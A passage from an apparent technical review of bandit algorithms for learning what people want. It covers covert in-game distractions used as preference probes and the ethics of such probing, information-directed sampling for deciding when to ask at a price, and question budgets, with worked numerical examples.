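With the goal-focused player, the bandits' player models improved quickly, then began to get worse around turn 140, after about 40 distractions. Vinogradov and Harrison call this *overshooting*. Once the algorithm has found the player's favourite, it offers little else, and the model's estimate of that preference becomes too high.

Suppose the manager adds a book every turn to a room that also has something to look at, someone to talk to and something to touch. The player wants to read on 11 turns out of 15 and to eat on one. There is no food, so assume the player spends that turn walking, which the model doesn't count. Reading then makes up 11 of the 14 recorded actions, or 79%, although the player wanted to read on only 73% of turns. If the room contains only the book, every recorded action is reading and the model's figure rises to 100%.

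As with the monsters, the manager adapts the game to what it has learned and then treats the result as further evidence. This happens because a bandit algorithm is designed to collect rewards, and it collects the most by offering the player's favourite. An accurate player model also needs good estimates of the other four preferences, which requires offering things the player will usually ignore. With the novelty-focused player, the error sometimes helped by chance, bringing the bandits closer to the true weights than the manager that offered all five types, but Vinogradov and Harrison describe the effect as inconsistent and often harmful.

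### Offering several distractions at once

In 2024, Vinogradov and Harrison, in *Using Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models*, let the manager add two or three distractions each turn. A *combinatorial bandit* algorithm chooses a set of arms in each round instead of one. Theirs calculates a score for each action type,

$$\bar{\mu}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{3 \ln t}{2\,T_i}}$$

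where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average reward of type $i$, $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $T_i$ is how many times the manager has offered that type. It then offers the types with the highest scores. The second term is the usual bonus for rarely tried arms.

The following made-up numbers show the state after 20 rounds with two distractions each.

| Type | Times offered | Times taken | Average | Bonus | Score |
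|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.36 |
| Eat | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Look | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Talk | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Touch | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The manager would next offer reading, the likely favourite, and eating, which has the least evidence against it. Only the distraction the player chooses earns a reward, so a 0 no longer necessarily means that the player dislikes that option. They may have liked the food but preferred the book.

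The researchers also tried to reduce the number of additions. If the algorithm picks a type that is already in the room, the manager adds nothing and counts any use of the existing objects of that type. This made the player model more accurate, because the algorithm could learn from things the player was doing anyway. But it only reduced the average number of distractions from 2 per turn to 1.93, since the algorithm soon concentrated on types that the room didn't contain.

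With simulated players, all the combinatorial versions beat epsilon-greedy when the new favourite was missing from the game. Three distractions per turn, or two when existing objects were counted, came close to offering all five types. The algorithm also overshot again with the exploration-focused player. Vinogradov and Harrison infer that it had identified this player's new favourite within 20 turns, but it kept adding distractions for another 80.

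### Trying it with people

They then tested the method with people, using a larger game of 36 rooms and five new action types: diplomacy, crafting, combat, stealth and magic. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and removed one who mostly entered commands the game couldn't process. Participants had to act as though they preferred diplomacy for 20 turns and then crafting. From five turns after the switch until turn 75, the manager added two distractions whenever a participant entered a new room. Apart from these distractions, the game contained nothing to craft with.

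The player model moved quickly towards crafting once the distractions appeared and then levelled off, much as it had with the simulated players. The result depended on which turns the researchers included. Counting from the start of the game included 20 turns of diplomacy, which made the new preference harder to see, while counting from the first distraction left out the five turns just after the switch. A manager that has to detect the change itself would also have to choose which turns to count, but without knowing when the preference changed.

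This shows that people who want crafting will use crafting objects when a game offers them. The researchers had told the participants what to prefer, so the result doesn't show that the manager can discover people's own preferences. Without a group that received random distractions, the study also can't show how much the algorithm helped.

Some participants revealed the new preference before any distraction appeared. They typed commands such as "craft" even though the game didn't allow them, and the researchers counted these as crafting. The simulated players could choose only from the actions available, so they never gave this kind of evidence. A manager could look for such failed attempts before adding a distraction, without taking any more of the player's attention. Such attempts might be rarer among people who haven't just read an instruction to prefer crafting.

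The distractions were hard to design. At first, they all ended in failure so that they wouldn't affect the story. A monster would turn out to be a pile of branches, or a deer would run away. People in preliminary tests found this discouraging, learned to recognise the objects and often stopped interacting with them. The researchers then made most distractions end in a small success, such as gaining a few experience points or a piece of cloth. People kept interacting with these, but Vinogradov and Harrison suspect that the rewards may have made the distractions too enticing.

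Both versions can give the manager misleading evidence. Someone who ignores a piece of iron may like crafting but expect another disappointment, and someone who picks it up may only want the points. Suppose 70% of players who prefer crafting would pick up a piece of plain cloth, compared with 10% of the others. Picking it up then multiplies the odds that a player prefers crafting by 7. If a prize raises these figures to 90% and 60%, more players pick up the cloth, but doing so multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

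A distraction also has to belong clearly to one type. Early combat distractions included equipment that players could pick up, but a player might want a sword to fight with or to take apart for crafting. The researchers replaced the equipment with animals and monsters that players could only attack.

### Do the bandits disturb people less?

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, bandit algorithms can minimise the number of intrusive elements. In the experiment, however, all three bandit algorithms added one distraction on each of 100 turns, as did the random manager. Only the manager that offered all five types added more, with 500 in total. The bandits got more accurate models than the random manager from the same number of distractions. They also added fewer unwanted ones, because a type that the player ignores has a low average reward and the algorithm chooses it less often.

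The 2024 method used roughly twice as many distractions as the single-choice bandits, or three times as many in one version. It was more accurate, but the simulation did not model players being bothered by the number of objects. The most accurate policy was usually to put one distraction of each type in every room. Vinogradov and Harrison reject that policy for people because it would overwhelm them, but the algorithm's reward includes no penalty for overwhelming players.

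In both papers, the algorithm chooses which disruption to make, but not whether to make one. Adding an option to do nothing wouldn't be enough, because a distraction earns either 0 or 1, so its average can't fall below the 0 that doing nothing would earn. The algorithm would also need a penalty for each distraction, or some other reason to stop. The overshooting suggests that stopping earlier would have helped even if distractions bothered nobody, since the goal-focused player's model was more accurate after 40 distractions than after 100.

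In the 2024 paper, Vinogradov and Harrison give a different reason to expect little disturbance. They want distractions to tempt players who have lost interest in the quest, while players who are enjoying it ignore them. If this worked perfectly, the players whose enjoyment an interruption could most reduce would hardly notice it. But the novelty-focused player reacted to new objects regardless of its preferences, and curious people may do the same. Neither paper measures whether distractions annoyed anyone or made the game less enjoyable.

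The experiments also didn't compare distractions with asking the player. As a rough comparison, if the five types are equally likely to be the favourite, and a player takes up a distraction 11/15 of the time when it matches their favourite and 1/15 of the time when it doesn't, the first distraction yields about 0.27 bits of information. A direct question with five options yields 1.2 bits if people choose the right one 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the rest at random. It is therefore better to start with the question unless it bothers the player more than about 4.4 times as much as a distraction does. In an absorbing game it might, because a menu about preferences reminds people that they are dealing with software. A player who is asked could also say that they want none of the five, or that they would like to stop playing, which no distraction in these experiments would reveal.

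### Probing people without telling them

Distractions are meant to look like an ordinary part of the game, which makes them *covert* probes. The advantages are that the player doesn't have to stop and think about their preferences, and the manager sees what the player does instead of what they say they would do. But people can't decline a probe they don't know about. Someone annoyed by direct questions can ignore them or look for a way to turn them off, while someone who mistakes distractions for bad game design has no reason to look for that setting.

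Keeping a change hidden is also difficult if it contradicts what the person already knows. Robertson, Cardona-Rivera and Young (2020), in *Invisible Dynamic Mechanic Adjustment in Virtual Reality Games*, had people play short text stories and timed how long they spent on each sentence. In one story, the player sells a fake medicine that can't heal anyone, and must then choose which of two dying men to give it to. In the inconsistent version, the medicine works. The 86 people who passed an attention check took 244 milliseconds longer on average to read inconsistent sentences than consistent ones, which took about two seconds. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation in reading times. A pause shows that people noticed something, but doesn't show whether they minded. A book left in a market square doesn't contradict anything the player already knows,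 so it would probably attract less notice than a fake medicine that works.

An earlier bandit experiment shows how covert probing can become deception. *Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gray, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied whether people exercise more after comparing themselves with someone more active or less active. For three weeks, 48 students wore step counters and were asked to visit a website each day, where they picked one of four profiles to read. In one group, a bandit algorithm chose whether the profiles described people who walked more than the student, people who walked less or a mixture. Its reward combined the student's steps that day with how motivated they said they were. For the other group, the choice was random.

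Reported motivation rose by 0.111 points on a five-point scale in the bandit group and by 0.013 in the random group, a difference that was barely significant ($p = 0.047$). The difference in steps was not significant. The researchers had invented all the profiles but presented them as real people. The students had agreed to take part in a study about attitudes towards health, but they couldn't agree to being compared with fictional people because they didn't know the people were fictional. The profiles were meant to change how much the students exercised as well as to measure their reactions, so the students had more at stake than a player who finds a useless book.

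Some people affected by covert probes never chose to use the system. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, proposed that an autonomous car could edge into another driver's lane to learn how that person drives. This can reveal more than waiting and watching, and a car can't easily ask the other driver. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a paper about communication between drivers, uses information gain about the other driver's preferences in planning lane changes. That driver isn't the principal, gets no benefit from a better estimate of their driving style and may have to brake. A disruption penalty that counts only the passenger's inconvenience would leave out the effect on the other driver.

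Conversation allows a milder kind of covert probe. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train a language model to learn about its user by asking questions or varying its style. After each turn, the model receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

where $\phi$ scores its belief about what type of user it is talking to, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If $\phi$ is the probability it gives to the correct type and $\gamma$ is 1, a turn that raises this from 0.3 to 0.7 earns 0.4. The rewards for a whole conversation then add up to the final score minus the starting one, so the model can't earn more by spreading the same learning over extra probes. In theory, the extra reward speeds up training without changing which behaviour is best. In tests with simulated users, the trained model learned more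 about them and adapted better than one trained without it. But the reward includes no penalty for bothering the user, and someone who gets a suddenly chatty answer may not realise that the assistant could learn something from their reaction.

Designers can ask for consent without announcing every probe. A game could explain at the start that it sometimes adds objects to learn what the player enjoys, and offer a setting to turn this off. It could also show players the resulting model and let them correct it, which would combine covert probes with an occasional direct question. Players who know about the distractions might treat every odd object as a test, making their reactions harder to interpret. But Vinogradov and Harrison's preliminary participants learned to recognise distractions from the way they ended, so players may become suspicious even if the game doesn't tell them about the distractions.

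## Bandit algorithms when every question has a price

The bandit algorithms in the game experiments chose which distraction to add on each turn, and they always added one because distractions carried no penalty. When each probe carries a penalty, an algorithm has to decide every time whether to learn or to do its task. Jeon and Van Roy study this choice in the *bandit alignment problem*, where the system never observes how well it is doing and can find out what people want only by asking, at a penalty.

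### Unknown outcomes and unknown tastes

Suppose a system orders lunch for an office from one of 16 restaurants. Each dish is either spicy or mild, and the system doesn't know how often each restaurant sends spicy food or whether people like spicy food from that restaurant. In each round, it can either order from a restaurant or ask someone whether they would want a spicy dish from there. When it orders, it sees whether the dish is spicy but never whether anyone enjoyed it.

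Let $\phi$ be the probability that a restaurant's dish is spicy, and $\theta$ the probability that the person asked says they want it spicy. The expected reward from ordering there is the chance that the dish matches the taste:

$$\phi\,\theta + (1-\phi)(1-\theta)$$

If a restaurant sends spicy food 90% of the time and people want it spicy 80% of the time, ordering there earns 0.74 on average. The system has to learn both numbers, because a restaurant that reliably sends spicy food could be the best or the worst choice.

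In the version Jeon and Van Roy analyse, the system initially treats all values of $\phi$ and $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A question has a reward of −1 and uses up the round, so its regret is 1 plus the reward the best restaurant would have given. With 16 restaurants, that reward averages about 0.80, so a typical question adds about 1.8 to the regret.

The model deliberately makes answers random, so if $\theta$ is 0.6, each answer has a 60% chance of being "spicy", however often the system repeats the question. This makes sense if the system asks a different employee each time. One person would probably just repeat their first answer, so the model fits a large group better than a single principal.

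### Choosing whom to ask

Jeon and Van Roy based their problem on the *hidden-utility bandit*, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues introduced in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023). There, the system can question several people, called teachers, who share the same preferences but differ in reliability and in what it costs to ask them. Their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by the teacher's reliability, $\beta$. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost never makes a mistake. An office system might use such a model to decide whether to ask the office manager, who knows roughly what everyone eats, or a busy engineer who knows exactly.

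A less reliable teacher can be more informative than a nearly perfect one. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a system recommends conferences to a student and asks professors which kind of paper is more relevant. Benchmark papers are worth 5. If application papers are worth 8, the student should read papers from the conference that publishes mostly those, but if they are worth 6, another conference is slightly better. A nearly perfect professor prefers application papers in both cases, so the answer doesn't help the system choose a conference. A professor with $\beta = 1$ would prefer them 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so the system can learn how much more they are worth from how often the professor makes mistakes.

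However, the noisy professor in the experiment has a $\beta$ of only 0.01, so the two percentages are 50.75 and 50.25. The system would need tens of thousands of answers to tell them apart.

Their algorithm, *active teacher selection*, simulates possible futures to decide whether to ask a question and whom to ask. An earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), also chose among teachers of differing reliability, but it didn't penalize asking. Freedman and colleagues tested their algorithm on 20 versions of the conference task, with 1,000 steps in each run. It earned more than algorithms that spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps learning and then stopped. It did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

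These comparisons were fairly easy to win, because the algorithms with a fixed learning period had to rely on the professor with $\beta = 0.01$, and choosing a professor at random often meant asking one whose answers were worthless or nearly so. When the researchers raised the price of asking, the algorithm asked less, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less overall, as expected.

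In a second experiment, the "teachers" were Covid-19 tests and the arms were vaccines. A policy that picked vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average than active teacher selection. An ideal planner would do at least as well as any policy that never tests, so the approximate planner used for active teacher selection probably used too many tests. Active teacher selection did identify the best vaccine, which the random policy couldn't do, but doing so earned no separate reward.

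Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system that rates some people as unreliable will ask them less often, and may leave out their views. This matters more if people want different things, because the model would treat their disagreement as error.

Jeon and Van Roy leave out the choice of whom to ask and give every question the same price. Because planning far ahead becomes too slow in large problems, they look for a simpler rule that the system can apply in each round.

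### Why simpler rules keep losing

Asking at a fixed rate makes regret grow in proportion to time. If a system asks at least one question in every $\tau$ rounds with probability $\delta$ or more, its regret after $T$ rounds is at least $\delta T/\tau$.

Epsilon-greedy has this problem if ε stays constant, because its random choices keep including questions. Jeon and Van Roy apply the same criticism to AI companies that collect human feedback before releasing a model and then repeat the process on a schedule. The criticism depends on preferences staying the same, as they do in this setting.

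A system could instead ask all its questions at the beginning. Jeon and Van Roy consider one that gathers as much information as it can for a fixed number of rounds and then always takes the action that looks best. Suppose the office system then has a 5% chance of having settled on a restaurant that is 0.1 worse than the best. The expected loss is 0.005 per round, which is 5 over 1,000 rounds and 5,000 over a million. The system can't correct the mistake by watching, because it sees the dishes but not whether anyone likes them.

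This result assumes that the length of the first phase doesn't depend on how long the system will run. A designer who knows $T$ can do better. After $n$ questions, the system's estimates are typically wrong by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with a fixed number of restaurants the regret is at most roughly

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. If $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, both terms grow like $T^{2/3}$, which is slower than $T$. For a million rounds, that would mean about 10,000 questions. The designer of an assistant rarely knows how long someone will use it, though, and nobody wants to answer most of its questions in the first week.

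Thompson sampling fails for a different reason. It takes only actions that would be best in some possible state of the world. A question earns −1 and every restaurant earns at least 0, so Thompson sampling never asks a question. Upper confidence bound methods never ask one either, because they also try only actions that might be best.

Without answers, $\theta$ remains equally likely to be above or below one half, and every restaurant has an expected reward of exactly 0.5, however much the system learns about its food. With 16 restaurants, the system loses about 0.3 per round forever. (Jeon and Van Roy state that Thompson sampling would pick restaurants uniformly at random. With three or more restaurants, it may favour those with predictable food, since they are more likely to be either very good or very bad, but the loss is the same.)

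### Regret per bit

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) illustrates the blind spot with a simple game. One of $K$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action gives at most 1/2, but taking it once reveals which action is the good one, because the exact reward depends on the answer. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because that action can't be the best. Instead it tries the others one at a time, and when $K = 16$ it fails 7.5 times on average before finding the right one.

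Their alternative, *information-directed sampling*, takes the extra action. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of the possible actions to minimise the *information ratio*:

$$\Gamma = \frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gain}}$$

The ratio is low when the system loses little or learns a lot. Because the regret is squared, halving it lowers the ratio as much as quadrupling the information gain. Changing the units of reward or information multiplies every ratio by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice. Russo and Van Roy also prove that the system never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

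In one round in the office, the best restaurant earns 0.7 on average according to the system's belief, but it is uncertain which restaurant that is, and the one that currently looks best earns only 0.5. Ordering there has an expected regret of 0.2 and an information gain of 0.01 bits. The best question has a regret of $0.7 + 1 = 1.7$ and a gain of 0.20 bits.

Always ordering has a ratio of $0.2^2/0.01 = 4$, and always asking has one of $1.7^2/0.20 = 14.45$. If the system asks with probability $q$, the ratio is

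$$\Gamma(q) = \frac{(0.2 + 1.5q)^2}{0.01 + 0.19q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3(0.01 + 0.19q) = 0.19(0.2 + 1.5q)$, so $q \approx 0.028$. The system orders lunch 97.2% of the time and asks 2.8% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 3.82.

In general, if ordering has regret $r_1$ and gain $g_1$, and asking has a higher regret $r_2$ and a higher gain $g_2$, the best probability of asking is

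$$q = \frac{r_1}{r_2 - r_1} - \frac{2g_1}{g_2 - g_1}$$

or 0 if this is negative, or 1 if it is above 1. The system asks more when ordering is likely to be a mistake and less when ordering is itself informative. The table shows what happens at other prices.

| Price of a question | Regret of asking | Chance of asking | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 9.5% | 3.10 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.8% | 3.82 |
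| 2 | 2.7 | 0 | 4.00 |

The system stops asking once the price reaches 1.4, but only while its belief stays the same. As it orders more lunches, it learns less from each one, and the second term in the formula shrinks. If ordering taught it nothing more and the other numbers didn't change, it would ask 13.3% of the time at a price of 1 and 8% at a price of 2.

Without randomness, a system can get stuck. If the action that looks best reveals nothing, taking it leaves the system's belief unchanged, so a rule that always makes the same choice given the same belief will repeat that action forever. Information-directed sampling keeps some chance of choosing a different action.

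A rule based on the value of information can get stuck in this way. Russo and Van Roy compare their method with the *knowledge gradient*, which adds up how much one observation would improve all the remaining decisions. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds 75% of the time with probability 0.2 and 25% of the time otherwise. A single success would raise the second option's expected success rate only from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. No single observation can change the decision, so the knowledge gradient never tries the second option, even with a million rounds left. On average, it gets 0.05 fewer successes per round than always choosing the better option would. Information-directed sampling tries the second option occasionally, because each result slightly reduces uncertainty about which option is better.

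### A bound on the regret

The square in the ratio also makes it possible to limit the total regret. Let $r_t$ be the expected regret in round $t$, $g_t$ the information gain and $\Gamma_t$ the ratio. Then $r_t = \sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_t r_t \le \sqrt{\sum_t \Gamma_t}\;\sqrt{\sum_t g_t}$$

So regret stays low if the system pays little for each bit and doesn't have many bits to learn.

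The second sum grows at most logarithmically, because after about $n$ observations of the same kind, the next one adds at most $1/(2n)$ units of information. Jeon and Van Roy show that the total is at most $|A| \ln(4T)$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, including questions. They use natural logarithms, so each unit is 1.44 bits.

To limit the first sum, they invent a simpler algorithm for comparison. It uses Thompson sampling to pick a restaurant, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it asks about that restaurant instead of ordering from it. Information-directed sampling has the lowest possible ratio in every round, so its ratio can't be higher than this algorithm's. For small $\varepsilon$, they show that

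$$\sum_t \Gamma_t \le \frac{|A|\,T}{\varepsilon} + 32\,\varepsilon^2 T^2$$

The first term is large if the simpler algorithm asks too rarely, and the second is large if it asks too often. They set $\varepsilon = \sqrt{|A|/T}$, which makes the sum at most $33\sqrt{|A|\,T^3}$ when there are enough rounds. Combining the two limits gives

$$R(T) \le \sqrt{33 \ln(4T)}\;|A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

Regret therefore grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The rules that Jeon and Van Roy reject all fail to achieve this.

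The bound is very loose, however. With 16 restaurants there are 32 actions, and after 10,000 rounds the bound is about 250,000, even though regret can't exceed 2 per round, or 20,000 in total. The bound falls below 2 per round only after about a billion rounds.

Their own inequality also supports a better result. If $\varepsilon$ is $\tfrac14(|A|/T)^{1/3}$ instead, the first sum is at most $6|A|^{2/3}T^{4/3}$, and

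$$R(T) \le \sqrt{6 \ln(4T)}\;|A|^{5/6}\,T^{2/3}$$

This becomes informative after about 600,000 rounds, still far more than most assistants will have with one person. It grows at the same rate as asking first for a well-chosen time, but information-directed sampling doesn't need to know $T$.

The same argument covers the simpler algorithm that Jeon and Van Roy use for comparison. A designer who knows roughly how long the system will run could therefore add occasional questions to Thompson sampling and get the same guarantee with much less computation. The proof shows that information-directed sampling avoids linear regret, but not that it is better than Thompson sampling with occasional questions.

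Freedman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using regret here. A system that starts out ignorant has to ask some questions and is penalized for asking them, but regret compares it with a system that already knows the best arm. They think it is fairer to compare it with the best possible policy that starts from the same belief. An assistant with high regret by the usual measure might be doing as well as that policy.

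### The simulation

Jeon and Van Roy simulated the problem with 16 arms and averaged the results over 10 random instances. They compared information-directed sampling with two systems that stopped exploring after 3,200 and 16,000 rounds. Both systems divided their exploration evenly among the 32 actions, so the first took each action about 100 times and the second about 500 times.

The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. This growth is slower than either bound allows, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that a better proof would give a bound that matches it. The other two systems' regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, both during exploration and afterwards. Even after trying every action 500 times, the second system didn't reliably find the best arm.

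But these were weak baselines. Half of their exploration rounds were questions, which added about 1.8 units of regret each, and the other half were spread over all the arms and added about 0.3 each. The shorter exploration phase should therefore have added around 3,400 units of regret. A system that never asked would need about 11,000 rounds to accumulate that much. Thompson sampling with occasional questions or an even shorter exploration phase would have been a harder test.

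The 10 instances also came from the distribution the system used as its starting belief. This is a reasonable way to check the theory, but it doesn't show what happens when that belief is wrong.

### Which information counts

Russo and Van Roy's version of information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best, while Jeon and Van Roy's counts information about every unknown number in the problem. The second measure is easier to calculate here, but it can reward the system for learning things that don't help it identify the best action.

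For example, suppose one restaurant's food is known to be spicy exactly half the time. Ordering there earns 0.5 on average, whatever people prefer. Asking about it can't improve any decision, yet Jeon and Van Roy's ratio counts information from the answer the same way as information about the most promising restaurant. Every question has the same regret, so the office system picks the one with the largest information gain, which is usually one it hasn't asked much. It therefore spreads its questions over all the restaurants, including those it would never choose.

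The effect can be large in a single round. Suppose the system in the earlier example could also ask whether people prefer paper or cloth napkins, and would gain one bit from the answer. The napkins don't affect the reward. With all information counted, the system would ask about napkins 11% of the time and wouldn't ask the useful question at all. With only information about the best restaurant counted, the napkin question has a gain of zero, and the system asks the useful one 2.8% of the time. (This assumes that the 0.01 and 0.20 bits in the example are about the best restaurant.)

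If people always gave the true answer, the system would ask about napkins only once. A long list of irrelevant details would still waste many questions, and noisy answers would waste even more. The seat question in the travel example has the same weakness.

Russo and Van Roy discuss the broader measure as a variation on their method and point out this danger. They prove a limit on regret for both versions. The limit for the original measure depends on the entropy of the best action, which is at most 4 bits for 16 arms. The limit for the broader measure depends on the entropy of everything unknown, which can be much larger.

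With their original measure, however, every action in the first round of the bandit alignment problem has zero information gain about the best restaurant, so the ratio is undefined. A spicy dish doesn't make a restaurant any more or less likely to be the best, because the system doesn't yet know whether people love spicy food or hate it. The answer "spicy" doesn't help on its own either, because the restaurant might never send any spicy dishes. The broader measure counts information about dishes and information about preferences separately, so the ratio is defined from the first round.

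A designer could use the broader measure but leave out anything that can't affect the reward, such as napkins. This would remove the obvious waste, but the system could still ask about restaurants already known to be mediocre, since their details affect the reward in principle.

### Short jobs and changing prices

Information-directed sampling doesn't account for how many rounds remain. In the office example, asking yields 1.5 less reward than ordering, and perfect knowledge would improve each later order by only 0.2 on average, so asking can't be worthwhile with eight or fewer rounds left. The system would still ask 2.8% of the time, because the ratio is the same on the last day as on the first. The value of information is a better guide for an assistant that will book only two trips for a traveller.

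Jeon and Van Roy also assume that the system knows the price and that it never changes. In practice, a question bothers people more at some times of day than at others. The rule can handle this if the system can estimate the current price. If the price is 2 while people are in meetings and 0.5 at other times, the office system would ask only at the other times, in 9.5% of those rounds. However, the proof doesn't cover a price that depends on the system's earlier questions. For example, asking a lot at the start might raise the price of later questions.

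Fixed preferences are an even stronger assumption, because players in the museum game often changed their style. After several hundred answers, the system estimates that another would add almost no information, so it rarely asks. If the office then hires people with different tastes, the old answers will outweigh the new ones for a long time.

More recent work has used prices and bandits separately. The language-model assistants of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues subtract a price for each question but choose questions by the value of information. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes methods that treat each possible comparison between answers as an arm and choose which comparisons to show human annotators. These methods work within an annotation budget instead of putting a price on each question.

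## Bandit algorithms with a fixed number of questions

A designer who doesn't know how heavily to penalize each question can limit the number of questions instead. Suppose the travel assistant has three trips to book and can ask only two questions. The traveller is going with different people each time, so an answer about one trip doesn't help with the others. As before, asking whether time or money matters more raises the chance of the right booking from 60% to 80%. If the right booking is worth 5 for a day out, 15 for a weekend away and 30 for a long holiday, the question is worth 1, 3 and 6 respectively.

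If the trips come up in that order and the assistant asks whenever an answer would help, it gains 4 and has no question left for the holiday. If it doesn't ask about the day out, it can ask about the holiday and gains 9.

### How a limit becomes a price

Let $v_t$ be the value of asking before decision $t$, and let $x_t$ be 1 if the assistant asks and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the designer requires only that the average number of questions is at most $B$. The usual way to handle such a limit is to subtract a *multiplier*, $\lambda$, for each question above it:

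$$E\Big[\sum_t x_t v_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(E\Big[\sum_t x_t\Big] - B\Big) = E\Big[\sum_t x_t (v_t - \lambda)\Big] + \lambda B$$

The term $\lambda B$ is the same whatever the assistant does, so the best rule is to ask when $v_t > \lambda$. The designer raises the multiplier $\lambda$ until the average number of questions falls to $B$.

Now suppose each of the three trips is equally likely to be a day out, a weekend or a holiday, and the assistant learns which kind each one is only when it has to book it. If it asks only when a question would gain more than some threshold between 1 and 3, it asks about weekends and holidays but not about days out. On average, it asks two questions and gains 9.

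The multiplier doesn't measure how much the questions bother the traveller. If every trip were worth twice as much, the multiplier would double, but the questions would be just as annoying.

An average of two also allows three questions, which the assistant would ask about 30% of the time. A hard cap of two rules this out, but then each question uses up one that might be worth more later. Working backwards from the last trip gives the value a question must exceed:

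| Questions left | Trips left, including this one | Ask if the answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one question and two trips left, saving the question for the last trip gains 3.33 on average. Asking about a weekend gains only 3, so the assistant should not ask, even though it would have asked if the same weekend had been the first trip. Following the table gains 8.04 on average, while asking at every opportunity gains 6.67.

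The zeros show a weakness of hard caps. With one question left on the last trip, the assistant would ask about a seat preference worth 0.1 if it had nothing better to ask, even though interrupting the traveller does at least 0.84 of harm. A weekly cap would encourage trivial questions at the end of each week. Subtracting the harm of interrupting from each question's value, as well as imposing the cap, prevents this.

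Bandit theorists usually study such limits as *bandits with knapsacks*. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) uses a version in which a learner has $B$ units of a resource to use over $T$ rounds. Each action can earn a reward and use some of the resource, but actions that use none earn nothing. *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes a version in which the game ends when the budget runs out, and contrasts it with problems that limit only the expected cost of the chosen action. An assistant doesn't quite fit the knapsack model, because it can still make good bookings after its last question.

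### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost* (2020) belongs to an earlier line of work on algorithms that incur a penalty each time they find out how well they did. For example, an assistant might book a hotel without asking the traveller, then decide whether to ask if they liked it.

The earlier estimate for a system that asks all its questions first connects this problem to budgets. With $k$ observations at a price of $c$ each, the total loss is about

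$$ck + \frac{T}{\sqrt{k}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, and the best choice is $k = (T/2c)^{2/3}$. Over 10,000 decisions, that is about 292 observations at a price of 1 and 73 at a price of 8. A designer could get the same behaviour from a price of 8 or a budget of 73. The two are interchangeable here because all the decisions have equal stakes, so the assistant has no reason to save its questions for a more important one.

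### Asking for the best action

Matteo Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, study a learner that plays $T$ rounds and, in up to $k$ of them, can ask which action is best. Their example is an online platform that has to decide which posts to flag as harmful but has only a few human reviewers. They assume the answers are always right.

Their algorithm picks the $k$ rounds at random in advance. In the other rounds it uses *Hedge*, a standard method that gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, the learner sees what every action would have lost and multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that action's loss and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. With $n$ actions and losses between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

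$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T \ln n},\ \frac{T \ln n}{k}\right\}$$

A few questions can reduce regret a lot, even though each affects only one round, because regret compares the learner with the best single action over all rounds. A learner that knows the best action for a particular round can do better than that. Let $G$ be the total advantage of choosing perfectly in every round over always taking the best single action. Asking in $k$ random rounds gains $kG/T$ on average. Hedge alone has a regret of at most about $\eta G + (\ln n)/\eta$. Setting $\eta = k/T$ makes the terms with $G$ cancel, which leaves $(T \ln n)/k$. Hedge learns the best action quickly when it rarely changes, and the questions gain a lot when it changes often.

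Russo and colleagues also consider a learner that sees losses only in the rounds when it asks a question. Its regret grows like $\min\{T/\sqrt{k},\ T^2/k^2\}$. The table gives both rates for 10,000 rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Questions | Regret if the learner always sees the losses | Regret if it sees them only when it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 464 | 22 | 464 |
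| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 25 |

An assistant that makes ten decisions a day would take almost three years to make 10,000, so 1,000 questions would be about one a day. Some people might accept that. But the middle column applies only if the assistant learns after every trip how good each alternative would have been, and a traveller who took the train can't say what the flight would have been like.

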